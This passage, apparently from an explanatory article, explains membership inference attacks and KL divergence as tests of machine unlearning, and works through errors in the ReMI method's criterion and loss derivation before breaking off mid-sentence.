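# Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Attack-Score Distributions as a Test of Neural Network Unlearning

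## What are machine unlearning, membership attacks and KL divergence?

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training examples from a trained machine learning model. One proposed way to check that it worked uses a membership inference attack, a method from privacy research that guesses whether an example was in a model's training data. The attack gives each example a score, and the check compares the scores of forgotten examples with those of examples the model never saw. The argument is that if unlearning worked, the two sets of scores should have the same distribution, so the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, should be zero.

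### Why deleting the record is not enough

When a company trains a neural network on customer records, the records are in a database and the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are in a separate file. Deleting a customer's row from the database does not change the weights.

The weights have no matching row to delete. Training runs through the examples in small batches, adjusting the weights after each batch to reduce the network's error on it. Each adjustment starts from the weights left by the previous one, so it depends on all the earlier batches. After dozens of passes over the data, one customer's contribution is spread across the weights and mixed with everyone else's. Subtracting it would require knowing how training would have gone without that customer. Nobody has a method for tracing such influence both accurately and efficiently, as Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues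 explain in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024). The influence is not always faint. Sula, Kumar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Silver Linings in the Shadows* that networks tend to memorise individual examples, especially when the model is complex, the training data scarce or the example unusual.

One reason for machine unlearning is legal. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the "right to be forgotten", obliges an organisation to erase someone's personal data without undue delay when, for instance, that person has withdrawn consent or the organisation processed the data unlawfully. The article has exceptions and does not mention trained models. Whether it applies to a model's weights depends on whether they still hold personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the GDPR's application consistent across countries,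 gave no blanket answer. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when nobody designed the model to reproduce it, so regulators have to judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. The EDPB says attackers may manage membership inference in realistic scenarios, so it is a natural thing to test for after a deletion.

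Besides privacy law, Triantafillou and colleagues mention another reason for unlearning, which is that some training data turns out to be harmful, incorrect or out of date.

### Retraining, the expensive right answer

A simple way to fully remove the influence of unwanted examples is to take them out of the training set and train a new network from scratch. The *original model* is the network trained on all the data. The *forget set* holds the training examples whose influence must be removed, and the *retain set* holds the rest. Training from scratch on the retain set gives the *retrained model*, which has no influence from the forget set. An unlearning procedure produces an *unlearned model*, usually by changing the original model's weights, and this model is meant to be as free of the forget set's influence as the retrained model.

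Cao and Yang defined machine unlearning in its modern form in 2015, with retraining as the standard. As *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) summarises their definition, a removal succeeds if the resulting model has the same distribution as a model retrained without the removed data. Training starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs on the same retain set give different networks, and the unlearned model can't be expected to match a retrained one weight for weight. Instead, nobody who receives a model should be able to tell which of the two procedures produced it. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models, argues for reserving the word "unlearning" for this goal, whether a method reaches it exactly or approximately. A chatbot that merely declines to discuss the forgotten material may still be influenced by it.

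Even retraining can fail to protect privacy. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* cites a proof that some tasks are harmless as long as nobody deletes anything, but a few deletion requests let an adversary reconstruct almost all of the *remaining* data. Nearly everyone in the field still uses retraining as the standard for comparison.

The more immediate problem with retraining is its cost. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, cost over $100 million. Deletion requests keep arriving, and *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes retraining for each one as often impractical. Retraining also requires the company to still have the original data.

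Some methods reduce the computation needed for retraining. Hayes and colleagues describe one by Bourtoule and colleagues that splits the training data into shards, trains a model on each, and combines the models' predictions. Deleting an example then requires retraining only the model trained on its shard. If deletion requests affect most of the shards, the method no longer saves computation. Each shard must also be large enough to train a decent model.

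Approximate methods give up the guarantee. They adjust the original model in a fraction of the time retraining takes, and aim to bring it close to a retrained model. In a 2023 competition, Triantafillou and colleagues set the limit at roughly a fifth of the retraining time. Researchers then have to measure how close the two models are, and *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) finds little standardisation in how they do so. Comparing weights directly is a poor option because two networks with quite different weights can compute the same function. Many researchers therefore compare how the models behave, often using membership inference.

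### How a membership inference attack works

If a hospital trains a model on patients with a particular disease, anyone who can establish that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person has the disease. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) showed how to infer whether a record was in a classifier's training data using only the classifier's answers to queries.

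A classifier returns a probability for each class. A network that sorts photographs might give "cat" a probability of 0.97 for a picture from its training set and 0.71 for a new picture of a similar cat. Networks tend to be more confident, and more often right, on their training examples. The usual reason is overfitting, where the network picks up quirks of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones. The attacker doesn't know in advance how a particular network's outputs will differ between the two, so Shokri and colleagues learn the difference from imitations of that network.

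1. The attacker trains several *shadow models*, imitations of the target network, on data that resembles the target's training data. Since the attacker chose this data, the attacker knows which examples each shadow model learned from.
2. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training examples and with an equal number of examples that were new to it, and labels the outputs "in" and "out".
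3. On these labelled outputs the attacker trains a second classifier, the attack model, to tell "in" from "out". Shokri and colleagues train a separate one for each class, because the outputs look different from class to class.
4. The attacker queries the target network with the example in question and passes the output to the attack model, which returns a probability that the example was in the target's training data. That probability is the *attack score*.

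The attack can work with little inside knowledge. Shokri and colleagues attacked models they had built through Google's and Amazon's commercial services, without knowing what kind of model the services used. They also didn't strictly need real data for the shadow models. Against a Google-trained model that sorted shoppers into 100 purchasing styles, the attack's precision (the share of records it called members that really were members) was 0.935 with real shadow data and 0.896 with synthetic data made by querying the target. However, with synthetic data the attack identified only about half of the members, instead of nearly all.

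How well a membership attack works varies greatly with the target. Shokri and colleagues got these results for Google-trained models. They tested on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing gives a precision of 0.5.

| Task | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, 2 classes | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.503 |
| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 0.984 | 0.928 | 0.517 |
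| Purchases, 2 classes | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.505 |
| Purchases, 10 classes | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.550 |
| Purchases, 50 classes | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.860 |
| Purchases, 100 classes | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.935 |

As the purchase task gets more classes, the gap between training and test accuracy widens and the attack improves. On the census data there is almost no gap, and the attack does no better than random guessing. An attack that finds nothing in the original model is of little use for checking whether unlearning worked. Factors other than overfitting also matter. On the 100-class purchase task, one Amazon-trained model had a gap of about 0.50, compared with 0.34 for Google's, yet the attack's median precision was lower on the Amazon model (0.84, compared with 0.94).

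Shadow models are also optional. According to *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), calling an example a member when the model's confidence exceeds some threshold is nearly as accurate as a neural network attack built with shadow training. The attack above is *black-box*, meaning the attacker sees only the model's outputs. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker can also use the model's internals, such as its gradients (how the error on an example would change with each weight) and the activity of its intermediate layers.

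### Two histograms of scores

An evaluator runs the attack on a few thousand training examples (members) and a few thousand unseen ones (non-members), then sorts each group's scores into bins between 0 and 1 to make two histograms. If the attack works well, members' scores cluster near 1 and non-members' near 0, and the attack makes its mistakes where the histograms overlap. For a target like the census model, the two histograms would overlap almost completely.

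Sula and colleagues, whose paper contains the zero-divergence criterion, plot scores that separate far more cleanly than most rows of the table would suggest. Before unlearning, the scores of the forget set are very high, while those of *held-out data* (examples from the same source as the training data that the original model did not train on) average around 0.05%. Their choice of examples may have helped, because they picked forget sets from training examples that a membership classifier already recognised with high probability.

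Unlearning is then supposed to make the forget-set histogram match the held-out one. Measuring how close it has come requires a number for the difference between the two histograms.

### KL divergence

Take two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same bins, where $P(i)$ and $Q(i)$ are the shares of scores that fall in bin $i$. The KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

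The fraction is how many times more likely a score is to fall in bin $i$ under $P$ than under $Q$. Its logarithm measures how strongly a score in that bin suggests that the score came from $P$ rather than $Q$. The divergence is the average of this logarithm over scores drawn from $P$. For continuous scores, an integral over probability densities replaces the sum.

Two bins are enough to see how it behaves. Suppose half of the forget set gets a low score and half a high one, while 90% of the held-out data scores low and 10% high. With the forget set as $P$ and the held-out data as $Q$,

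$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx-0.294+0.805=0.511$$

and in the other direction

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx0.529-0.161=0.368$$

A single bin can contribute a negative amount, as the low bin does in the first sum, but the total can't fall below zero. The proof uses the inequality $\ln x\le x-1$, with equality only at $x=1$. If $P$ puts some mass in every bin, applying the inequality to each bin with $x=Q(i)/P(i)$ gives $-D(P\,\|\,Q)\le\sum_i\left(Q(i)-P(i)\right)=0$. Empty bins don't change the conclusion. The total is zero only if $P$ and $Q$ agree in every bin, so two distributions with equal averages can still have a positive divergence.

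The two directions differ because each one averages over its first distribution. The high bin, where the ratio is five to one, gets half of the weight when the forget set comes first but only a tenth when the held-out data does. So the KL divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, and anyone who reports one has to specify which distribution comes first. The unlearning criterion puts the forget set first.

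That choice has drastic consequences when held-out examples hardly ever score high. Keep the forget set split half and half, and let the held-out share of the high bin shrink:

| Held-out share in the high bin | Forget set to held-out | Held-out to forget set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 0.01 | 1.614 | 0.637 |
| 0.001 | 2.761 | 0.685 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.693 |

In the last row, the formula divides by zero. A high score would prove that an example came from the forget set, and an average that includes infinite evidence is infinite. The divergence would be infinite even if only one forget-set score in ten thousand were high, rather than half. The reverse direction stays finite, at $\ln 2$, because a bin that is empty under the first distribution adds nothing to the sum.

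The divergence also depends on the choice of bins. Merging two bins can lower it or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, and with a single bin it is always zero. A coarse histogram can therefore hide a difference that a finer one would show.

Two other measures are always finite. The Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of $P$ and $Q$ from their equal mixture, so it is symmetric and at most $\ln 2$. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the bin probabilities, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any one set of scores. In the first two-bin example, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.102 and the total variation distance is about 0.4. When the high bin has no held-out scores, the KL divergence from the forget set is infinite, but these measures are about 0.216 and 0.5.

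## What does the criterion demand, and where does it come from?

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) defined forgetting in neural networks as a KL divergence of zero between an unlearned model and one that never saw the forget set. The criterion of Sula and colleagues also requires a KL divergence of zero, but between distributions of attack scores, and this change loses most of the older definition's guarantees.

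### The definition from 2019

Golatkar and colleagues imagine an attacker who has the unlearned network and computes something from its weights, using what they call a *readout function*, $f$. Its output could be the network's error on the forget set, its confidence about one photograph, or the result of a membership inference attack. Only information that the attacker could not have got from a network trained on the retain set alone counts. For example, if the training data are photographs of faces, the attacker can guess without the network that the forgotten ones probably show two eyes, so that information doesn't count.

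Let $F$ be the forget set, $R$ the retain set and $w$ the weights that training produces. The unlearning procedure $S$ turns them into new weights $S(w)$. By Definition 1 of Golatkar and colleagues, $S$ is optimal for the readout $f$ if there is another procedure $S_0$, which does not depend on the forget set, such that

$$D\big(P(f(S(w))\mid R\cup F)\,\big\|\,P(f(S_0(w))\mid R)\big)=0$$

The first distribution describes what the attacker reads from a network trained on all the data and then put through unlearning. The second describes what the attacker reads from a network trained only on the retain set and then passed through $S_0$. In the simplest case, $S_0$ leaves the weights unchanged, so the second distribution is that of the retrained model. Golatkar and colleagues allow other choices because their unlearning method adds random noise to the weights. A noisy network never quite matches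 a noise-free one, so they add noise to the retrained network too.

The certificate of forgetting, $S_0$, would be worthless if it could depend on the forget set. Someone could then leave the original model untouched and choose as $S_0$ a procedure that ignores its input and trains from scratch on all the data. The divergence would be zero even though the network had forgotten nothing. Later definitions have the same safeguard. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) presents a definition of *certified unlearning* that requires the same reference algorithm for every possible forget set, and that algorithm uses only the retain set.

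Both distributions are taken over repeated training runs with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), because no two runs give quite the same network. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026), Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues give the same reason for using distributions in today's standard definition. Golatkar and colleagues approximated both distributions for a small logistic regression by training 100 times with different seeds.

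That doesn't work for deep networks, which have too many weights, so Golatkar and colleagues compute an upper bound instead. They train one network on all the data and another on the retain set, starting from the same seed, then add noise to both sets of weights and calculate the divergence between the two resulting distributions. When they made a network forget 100 photographs of one celebrity, the bound was about 3,000 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most 0.69 nats, so a bound this large can't rule out a membership attack. Computing the bound also requires retraining a network, which unlearning is meant to avoid.

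A model that matches a retrained one can still classify the forgotten examples correctly. When Golatkar and colleagues retrained without the 100 photographs, the network still identified about 85% of them correctly, because its training data still included other photographs of the same person. Triantafillou and colleagues explain that unlearning in this sense removes only the *additional* knowledge that came from training on the forget set.

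### What the older definition guarantees

Golatkar and colleagues prove two useful facts about this divergence. Proposition 1 turns it into a limit on what an attacker can learn. Suppose $Y$ is some attribute of the forget set, such as whether a particular person is in it. Then

$$\mathrm{MI}\big(Y;f(S(w))\big)\le\mathbb E_F\Big[D\big(P(f(S(w))\mid R\cup F)\,\big\|\,P(f(S_0(w))\mid R)\big)\Big]$$

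The left side is the mutual information, which measures how much the reading reduces uncertainty about $Y$ on average. The right side is the divergence from Definition 1, averaged over the possible forget sets. If that average is 0.02 nats, an attacker can learn at most 0.02 nats from the reading, out of the 0.69 nats in a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If the average is zero, an attacker can do no better than chance at telling whether the network trained on the forget set.

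The proof starts from the fact that the reading depends on $Y$ only through the forget set, so the reading can't carry more information about $Y$ than about the forget set. Its information about the forget set is the average KL divergence from the distribution of readings for each forget set to the distribution for all forget sets mixed together. Replacing the mixture with any other fixed distribution can't lower this average. The distribution of readings from $S_0$ can serve as the replacement because $S_0$ doesn't depend on the forget set.

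An evaluator rarely knows which readout an attacker will choose. Lemma 1 takes care of this, since for every $f$

$$D\big(P(f(S(w))\mid R\cup F)\,\big\|\,P(f(S_0(w))\mid R)\big)\le D\big(P(S(w)\mid R\cup F)\,\big\|\,P(S_0(w)\mid R)\big)$$

A readout gives the same value for many different settings of the weights. This is like merging bins in a histogram, which never raises a KL divergence. So if the two distributions of weights are equal, the divergence is zero for every readout, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

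### The same formula with attack scores

Sula and colleagues named their unlearning method ReMI, for Reverse Membership Inference. By their own Definition 1, an unlearning procedure $S$ is optimal for a given attack if

$$D\Big(P\big(G(I(S(w))|_F)\big)\,\Big\|\,P\big(G(I(w)|_H)\big)\Big)=0$$

- $w$ stands for the weights of the original model and $S(w)$ for those of the unlearned model.
- $F$ is the forget set and $H$ the held-out data. The subscript after the bar shows which examples go into the network.
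- $I$ collects the features that the attack uses. For a black-box attack these are the class probabilities, the predicted label and the loss (the network's error on the example). A white-box attack can add the model's internals.
- $G$ is the attack model, which turns the features of one example into an attack score.
- $P$ is the distribution of those scores over the examples in the set.

The criterion requires the scores of the forget set on the unlearned model to have the same distribution as the scores of held-out data on the original model. Unlike the 2019 definition, it uses unseen examples as the reference instead of a retrained model, takes distributions over examples instead of training runs, and considers one fixed attack instead of all possible readouts.

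### What the changes give up

Held-out data are much easier to obtain than a retrained model, but some researchers would avoid using a retrained model even if it were just as easy to obtain. Xu and Strohmer argue in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) that outsiders can't check a comparison with one. Nobody knows the retrained model in advance, and a company that can use fresh randomness at each check could produce passing outputs without deleting anything. Xu and Strohmer instead compare a single released model's outputs on retained data with its outputs on a mixture of retained and forgotten data.

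The drawback is that the criterion doesn't show how a model trained without the forget set would treat those examples. The forgotten photographs may be blurrier than average, or closely resemble photographs in the retain set. A retrained model might then score them differently from held-out data, so even that model might not meet the criterion.

Xu and Strohmer relate their own comparison to the retrained model by bounding the total variation distance between the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models on the original training data. The bound is the sum of three terms, which measure how well both models predict on retained data, how much the unlearned model's outputs reveal about the source of an example, and how differently the retrained model treats the two sources. If the outputs reveal nothing about the source, and each model's predictions have an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats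 from the true label probabilities, the first term is still $\sqrt{1/2}\,(\sqrt{0.01}+\sqrt{0.01})\approx0.14$. Calculating the third term requires training the retrained model, so the bound still depends on an unknown reference.

A test can also use the attack without held-out data. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) proposes that attack scores after unlearning should resemble those of a model that was never trained on the forget set.

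Comparing scores across examples instead of training runs saves even more computing. Golatkar and colleagues keep the data fixed and vary the random seed, while Sula and colleagues take one unlearned network and pool the scores of all its forgotten examples. But the pooled test doesn't protect individual examples. Suppose a retrained model would typically give one photograph a score of 0.2 and another 0.6, and the unlearned model gives them 0.6 and 0.2. The pooled histogram is the same, although the first photograph now looks much more like a member of the training set than it should. Under the 2019 definition, each photograph's score is a separate readout, so the mismatch would show.

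Some later tests evaluate each example separately. Hayes and colleagues, in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, use many models to estimate how each example scores after unlearning and how it scores when it was never in the training data. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) also uses the KL divergence, computing it for each input between the outputs of unlearned models and those of a chosen reference, such as retrained models.

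A deeper problem with judging a single network is that the same weights can arise with or without a particular person's data. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) found that training on different batches of examples can produce almost identical weight updates. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for the algorithm, and that nobody can prove it by inspecting the final model. Proposition 1 doesn't solve this problem, because it limits what a reading reveals when the forget set and the seed vary, and a whole histogram from one network is only one such reading.

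Golatkar and colleagues also state their definition for one readout at a time, but Lemma 1 lets them cover every readout by working with the weights. Sula and colleagues compare only the scores from one fixed attack. The lemma's inequality holds in only one direction, so when two score histograms match, the attack may have hidden a difference that another attack would find.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, prove that unlearned examples and non-members occupy different positions in feature space, the network's internal representation of its inputs. An attack can therefore fail to detect an example that the network has not forgotten.

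Sula and colleagues also fit their attack before unlearning starts, so it may miss traces that the unlearning leaves. Di, Yu and colleagues avoid this in *Adversarial Machine Unlearning* (2024) by training a new attack on the outputs of the unlearned model. Tu, Hu and Ma go further in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) and define the quality of unlearning by the worst case over all efficient attacks. Calculating that worst case exactly would take too much computation, so in practice they approximate it.

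### Scores from two different models

The second half of Sula and colleagues' formula contains $w$ rather than $S(w)$, so the held-out scores come from the original model. That model was trained on the forget set, whereas Golatkar and colleagues designed the condition on $S_0$ to keep the forget set out of the reference. As Sula and colleagues point out, using the original model has the practical advantage that the target stays fixed during unlearning. But unlearning changes how the network responds to every input, including held-out data, and an attacker who queries the company's service after the deletion gets only the unlearned model.

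Suppose the scores have these averages, all with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a normal distribution. (This is an idealisation, because normal curves with these values extend below zero and real scores can't.)

| Examples | Model that processes them | Average attack score |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Original | 0.3 |
| Held-out data | Unlearned | 0.1 |
| Forget set | Unlearned | 0.3 |

The criterion compares the attack scores of the forget set on the unlearned model with those of the held-out data on the original model. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1, so the divergence between them is zero.

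The attacker scores both kinds of example on the unlearned model. For a randomly chosen pair of one forgotten and one unseen example, the forgotten example's score minus the unseen example's is normal, with mean $0.3-0.1=0.2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.1^2}\approx0.141$. The attacker therefore ranks the forgotten example higher with probability $\Phi(0.2/0.141)\approx0.92$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This happens even though the model counts as perfectly unlearned under the criterion.

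The mistake can also go the other way. If forgotten and held-out examples both average 0.1 on the unlearned model, this attack can't separate them. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and averages $\Delta$ apart, the KL divergence is $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$. The criterion would use averages of 0.1 and 0.3, which with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives a divergence of $0.04/0.02 = 2$ nats.

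The repair is to score both sets on the unlearned model:

$$D\Big(P\big(G(I(S(w))|_F)\big)\,\Big\|\,P\big(G(I(S(w))|_H)\big)\Big)=0$$

In the example from the table, this divergence is 2 nats, consistent with the attacker's success. From here on, *score divergence* means the repaired version unless noted otherwise. This version fits how other researchers set up the problem. Di et al. and Tu et al. both ask an attacker to separate forgotten from unseen examples using the unlearned model. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who ignores the unlearning step from one who knows about it. The second attacker uses scores from the unlearned model to compare forgotten examples with unseen ones.

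### Why the criterion needs an accuracy term

A useless network can have a score divergence of zero. Suppose the unlearning procedure replaces the original model with one that gives all ten classes a probability of 0.1 for every image. Every example then has the same class probabilities and the same loss, so a black-box attack must give every example the same score, and the two histograms become identical spikes.

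The unrepaired criterion does little to prevent this. A single spike would not normally match its reference, a histogram of real scores from the original model, but the held-out scores of Sula and colleagues averaged only about 0.0005. With ten equal bins, at most 0.5% of scores with that average can lie outside the lowest bin. If the attack also puts the constant network's outputs in the lowest bin, as it well might for a network with no confidence in any prediction, the divergence is at most $\ln(1/0.995)\approx0.005$.

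Golatkar and colleagues saw the problem in their own definition, which a procedure can satisfy by setting the weights to a constant. Drowning the weights in noise has the same effect. They therefore minimise a sum that they call the Forgetting Lagrangian,

$$\mathbb E\big[L_R(S(w))\big]+\lambda\,D\big(P(S(w)\mid R\cup F)\,\big\|\,P(S_0(w)\mid R)\big)$$

where $L_R$ is the loss on the retain set and the number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to trade for forgetting. The trade was costly in their experiments. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the original model's test error was 14.4%. Retraining without 100 of the images gave 14.6%, while their two methods of forgetting those images gave about 20% and 21%.

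Later work has similar terms. Di and colleagues minimise the sum of the loss on the retain set and the attacker's success, and Xu and Strohmer cap how far the loss on retained data may rise above the best achievable. ReMI is meant to work without the retain set, so the accuracy term of Sula and colleagues uses the forget set and the held-out data. Because unlearning then trains the network on the held-out examples, they are no longer unseen, and testing the repaired criterion requires a fresh batch used in neither the original training nor the unlearning.

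## How is the criterion turned into a training objective?

Gradient descent can lower any quantity that varies smoothly with a network's weights. An attack score varies this way if the attack model is also a neural network, because a small change in the weights slightly changes the first network's outputs on a photograph, which changes the score. Sula and colleagues use this in their unlearning method, ReMI. They derive its loss from their criterion, but the derivation contains errors, and the loss and the KL divergence reach their minimums at different points.

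### ReMI's attack model

The attack model in ReMI receives four features of each example: the class probabilities, the predicted label, the loss, and the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights. The predicted label changes in discrete steps and provides no useful gradient, so only the other three features guide the unlearning. Using the loss gradients as a feature takes a lot of computation, because changing a score through them requires differentiating them again. On UTKFace, a dataset of face photographs, unlearning took 268 seconds on average, 196 of which were spent computing the attack part of the loss. However, the attack's accuracy on the forget set fell faster than when a black-box attack guided the unlearning.

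An outside attacker needs shadow models because they don't have the real training data. The company that trained the network does, so Sula and colleagues skip the shadow models. They run the network's own training examples and some unseen ones through the network, label the resulting features "member" or "non-member", and use them to train an attack model, which they call a *membership fingerprinting model*. Before unlearning, it was about as accurate as an attack built with shadow models. They kept the shadow-model attack for evaluating the unlearned networks.

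The shortcut weakens one of ReMI's advantages, that it works without the retain set. Unlearning itself doesn't use the retain set, but fitting the fingerprinting model requires the original training data. A company that no longer has that data would have to go back to shadow models trained on similar data.

Once fitted, the attack model stays fixed. Gradient descent then changes the target network until the attack model gives the forgotten examples low scores.

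### From the divergence to the loss

Let $s$ be the attack score of a forgotten example on the unlearned model and $t$ the score of a held-out example on the original model, with means $\mu_F$ and $\mu_H$. Sula and colleagues derive a usable loss from the KL divergence in their criterion (their Equation 5) in four steps.

1. They replace the divergence with a supposed upper bound, the log-ratio $\ln(P_F/P_H)$ of the two score distributions, on the grounds that probabilities are less than 1.
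2. They assume that both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and write the log-ratio as $-\frac12\left(\frac{s-\mu_F}{\sigma}\right)^2+\frac12\left(\frac{t-\mu_H}{\sigma}\right)^2$.
3. They drop the second term because the original model doesn't change during unlearning.
4. They replace the remaining term with $-\ln(\mu_F-s)$ and set $\mu_F$ to 1, since the forget set's scores start out close to 1. This gives $-\ln(1-s)$, their Equation 11.

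Step 1 is wrong. The divergence is the *average* log-ratio over the forget set's scores, and an average can exceed many of the values it averages. In the earlier two-bin example, where the forget set splits half and half and the held-out data 90 to 10, the log-ratio is $\ln(0.5/0.9)\approx-0.588$ in the low bin and $\ln(0.5/0.1)\approx1.609$ in the high bin. The divergence is 0.511, which is larger than the low bin's log-ratio, so the bound fails there. Multiplying by a probability shrinks a positive log-ratio but raises a negative one towards zero. The log-ratio is negative wherever a score is less likely for forgotten examples than for held-out ones, while a KL divergence is never negative. The largest log-ratio, 1.609 here, would be a valid upper bound.

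The normal distribution in step 2 is a poor fit for held-out scores that average 0.0005 and can't go below zero. A more serious problem is that a log-ratio has to compare the two distributions at the same score. Done that way, it is

$$\ln\frac{P_F(s)}{P_H(s)}=\frac{\mu_F-\mu_H}{\sigma^2}\left(s-\frac{\mu_F+\mu_H}{2}\right)$$

Averaging this over the forget set, where $s$ has mean $\mu_F$, gives the true divergence, $(\mu_F-\mu_H)^2/2\sigma^2$. Sula and colleagues instead evaluate one distribution at $s$ and the other at $t$. Each squared term in their expression then averages 1, so the expression averages $-\frac12+\frac12=0$ however far apart the two distributions are, and it can't be an upper bound on a positive divergence.

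Dropping a constant is harmless, but the held-out term that step 3 drops is constant only because of the mistake in step 2. In the correct log-ratio, $\mu_H$ multiplies $s$, so it can't be dropped. After step 3, the privacy part of the loss no longer depends on the held-out data.

Step 4 redefines $\mu_F$ from the average score on the unlearned model, which changes as unlearning proceeds, to the average score before unlearning. The term left after step 3 decreases as $s$ moves away from $\mu_F$ in either direction. Sula and colleagues choose the downward direction because unlearning is supposed to reduce the scores, and they use the logarithm to make the loss large when $s$ is near $\mu_F$. The resulting loss depends on how far a score has moved from the forget set's original average, whereas the criterion depends on how far the score still is from the held-out data.

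The final formula, $-\ln(1-s)$, is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for a classifier that outputs a probability of membership $s$ when the correct answer is "non-member". ReMI therefore trains the network to make the attack model output "non-member" with as much confidence as possible. This objective doesn't follow from the criterion, though it is a sensible way to defeat a particular attack.

### When the loss and the divergence agree

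Suppose held-out scores average 0.3 and both distributions have a standard deviation of 0.1. As unlearning lowers the forget set's average score, the two quantities change as follows.

| Average forget-set score | True divergence (nats) | ReMI's loss at that score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 2.30 |
| 0.6 | 4.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

Until the average reaches 0.3, both fall. Below 0.3 the divergence rises again while ReMI's loss keeps falling, and at a score of zero, where the loss is lowest, the divergence is back to 4.5 nats. (As before, normal curves are an idealisation for scores that can't be negative.)

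Pushing the forget set's scores to zero nearly matches the held-out distribution if held-out scores are already close to zero. Sula and colleagues observed a held-out average of 0.0005. With that average and a standard deviation of 0.01, moving the forget set's average to zero leaves a divergence of only about 0.001 nats. But held-out scores depend on the attack. Shokri and colleagues' attack on the census model did no better than guessing, and such an attack, trained on equal numbers of members and non-members, tends to give everything a score near 0.5. Pushing the forget set's scores to zero would then create a difference between forgotten and held-out examples that wasn't there before.

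*Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026) avoids this mistake in evaluation by measuring privacy as the distance between the attack's AUC (area under the curve) and 0.5. The AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. An AUC well below 0.5 can reveal membership as surely as one well above it, because an attacker can reverse the ranking. Other methods share ReMI's aim of low scores. According to *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, several heuristic unlearning methods are specifically designed to minimise membership attack scores.

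A loss can stay faithful to the criterion even under the assumption of normal scores. If the standard deviations $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_H$ may differ, the divergence is

$$\ln\frac{\sigma_H}{\sigma_F}+\frac{\sigma_F^2+(\mu_F-\mu_H)^2}{2\sigma_H^2}-\frac12$$

A training procedure could estimate the means and standard deviations from each batch and minimise this expression directly. The expression is zero only when both the means and the standard deviations match. If all the forgotten examples received the same score, $\sigma_F$ would be zero and the divergence would be infinite, whereas $-\ln(1-s)$ does not limit how tightly the scores cluster. To meet the repaired criterion, the procedure would also have to rescore the held-out data on the current model at each step.

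### The classification term

ReMI's complete loss adds a term for accuracy. With $w$ now standing for the weights as unlearning changes them, it is

$$0.02\,\big(L_F(w)+L_H(w)\big)+0.98\,\big(-\ln(1-s)\big)$$

where $L_F$ and $L_H$ are the classification losses on the forget set and the held-out data. Sula and colleagues tuned the privacy weight along with the learning rate, and settled on 0.98 for all sixteen combinations of dataset and architecture, which leaves 0.02 for classification.

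Despite the lopsided weights, accuracy matters more as the scores of forgotten examples fall. Suppose that the classification losses are 0.1 on the forget set and 1.0 on the held-out data. For a forgotten example with a score of 0.99, the privacy term is about 4.5 and the classification term is 0.022. When the score has dropped to 0.02, the privacy term is only about 0.020, roughly equal to the classification term.

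Both parts of the classification term have awkward side effects. $L_F$ trains the network to label the examples it is supposed to forget correctly, as the original training did. $L_H$ trains it on the held-out examples, so they are no longer unseen and any accuracy measured on them is inflated. Sula and colleagues credit this extra training for the slight gains in test accuracy that some of their networks showed after unlearning.

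### SG-Unlearn refits the attack

A network trained against a fixed attack has only that attack to evade. In SG-Unlearn, a method by Di and colleagues, the attack adapts to the network. They describe unlearning as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first, knowing that a follower will respond as well as possible. The leader is the *unlearner*, who chooses the network's weights, and the follower is an *auditor*, who uses the network's outputs to train the best available attack against it.

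The auditor runs the forget set and an equal number of test examples through the current network, and labels the outputs "member" and "non-member". This labelled collection is the *auditing set*, $A(w)$. One part of it serves for training the attack and the other for measuring its success, $M$. The unlearner solves

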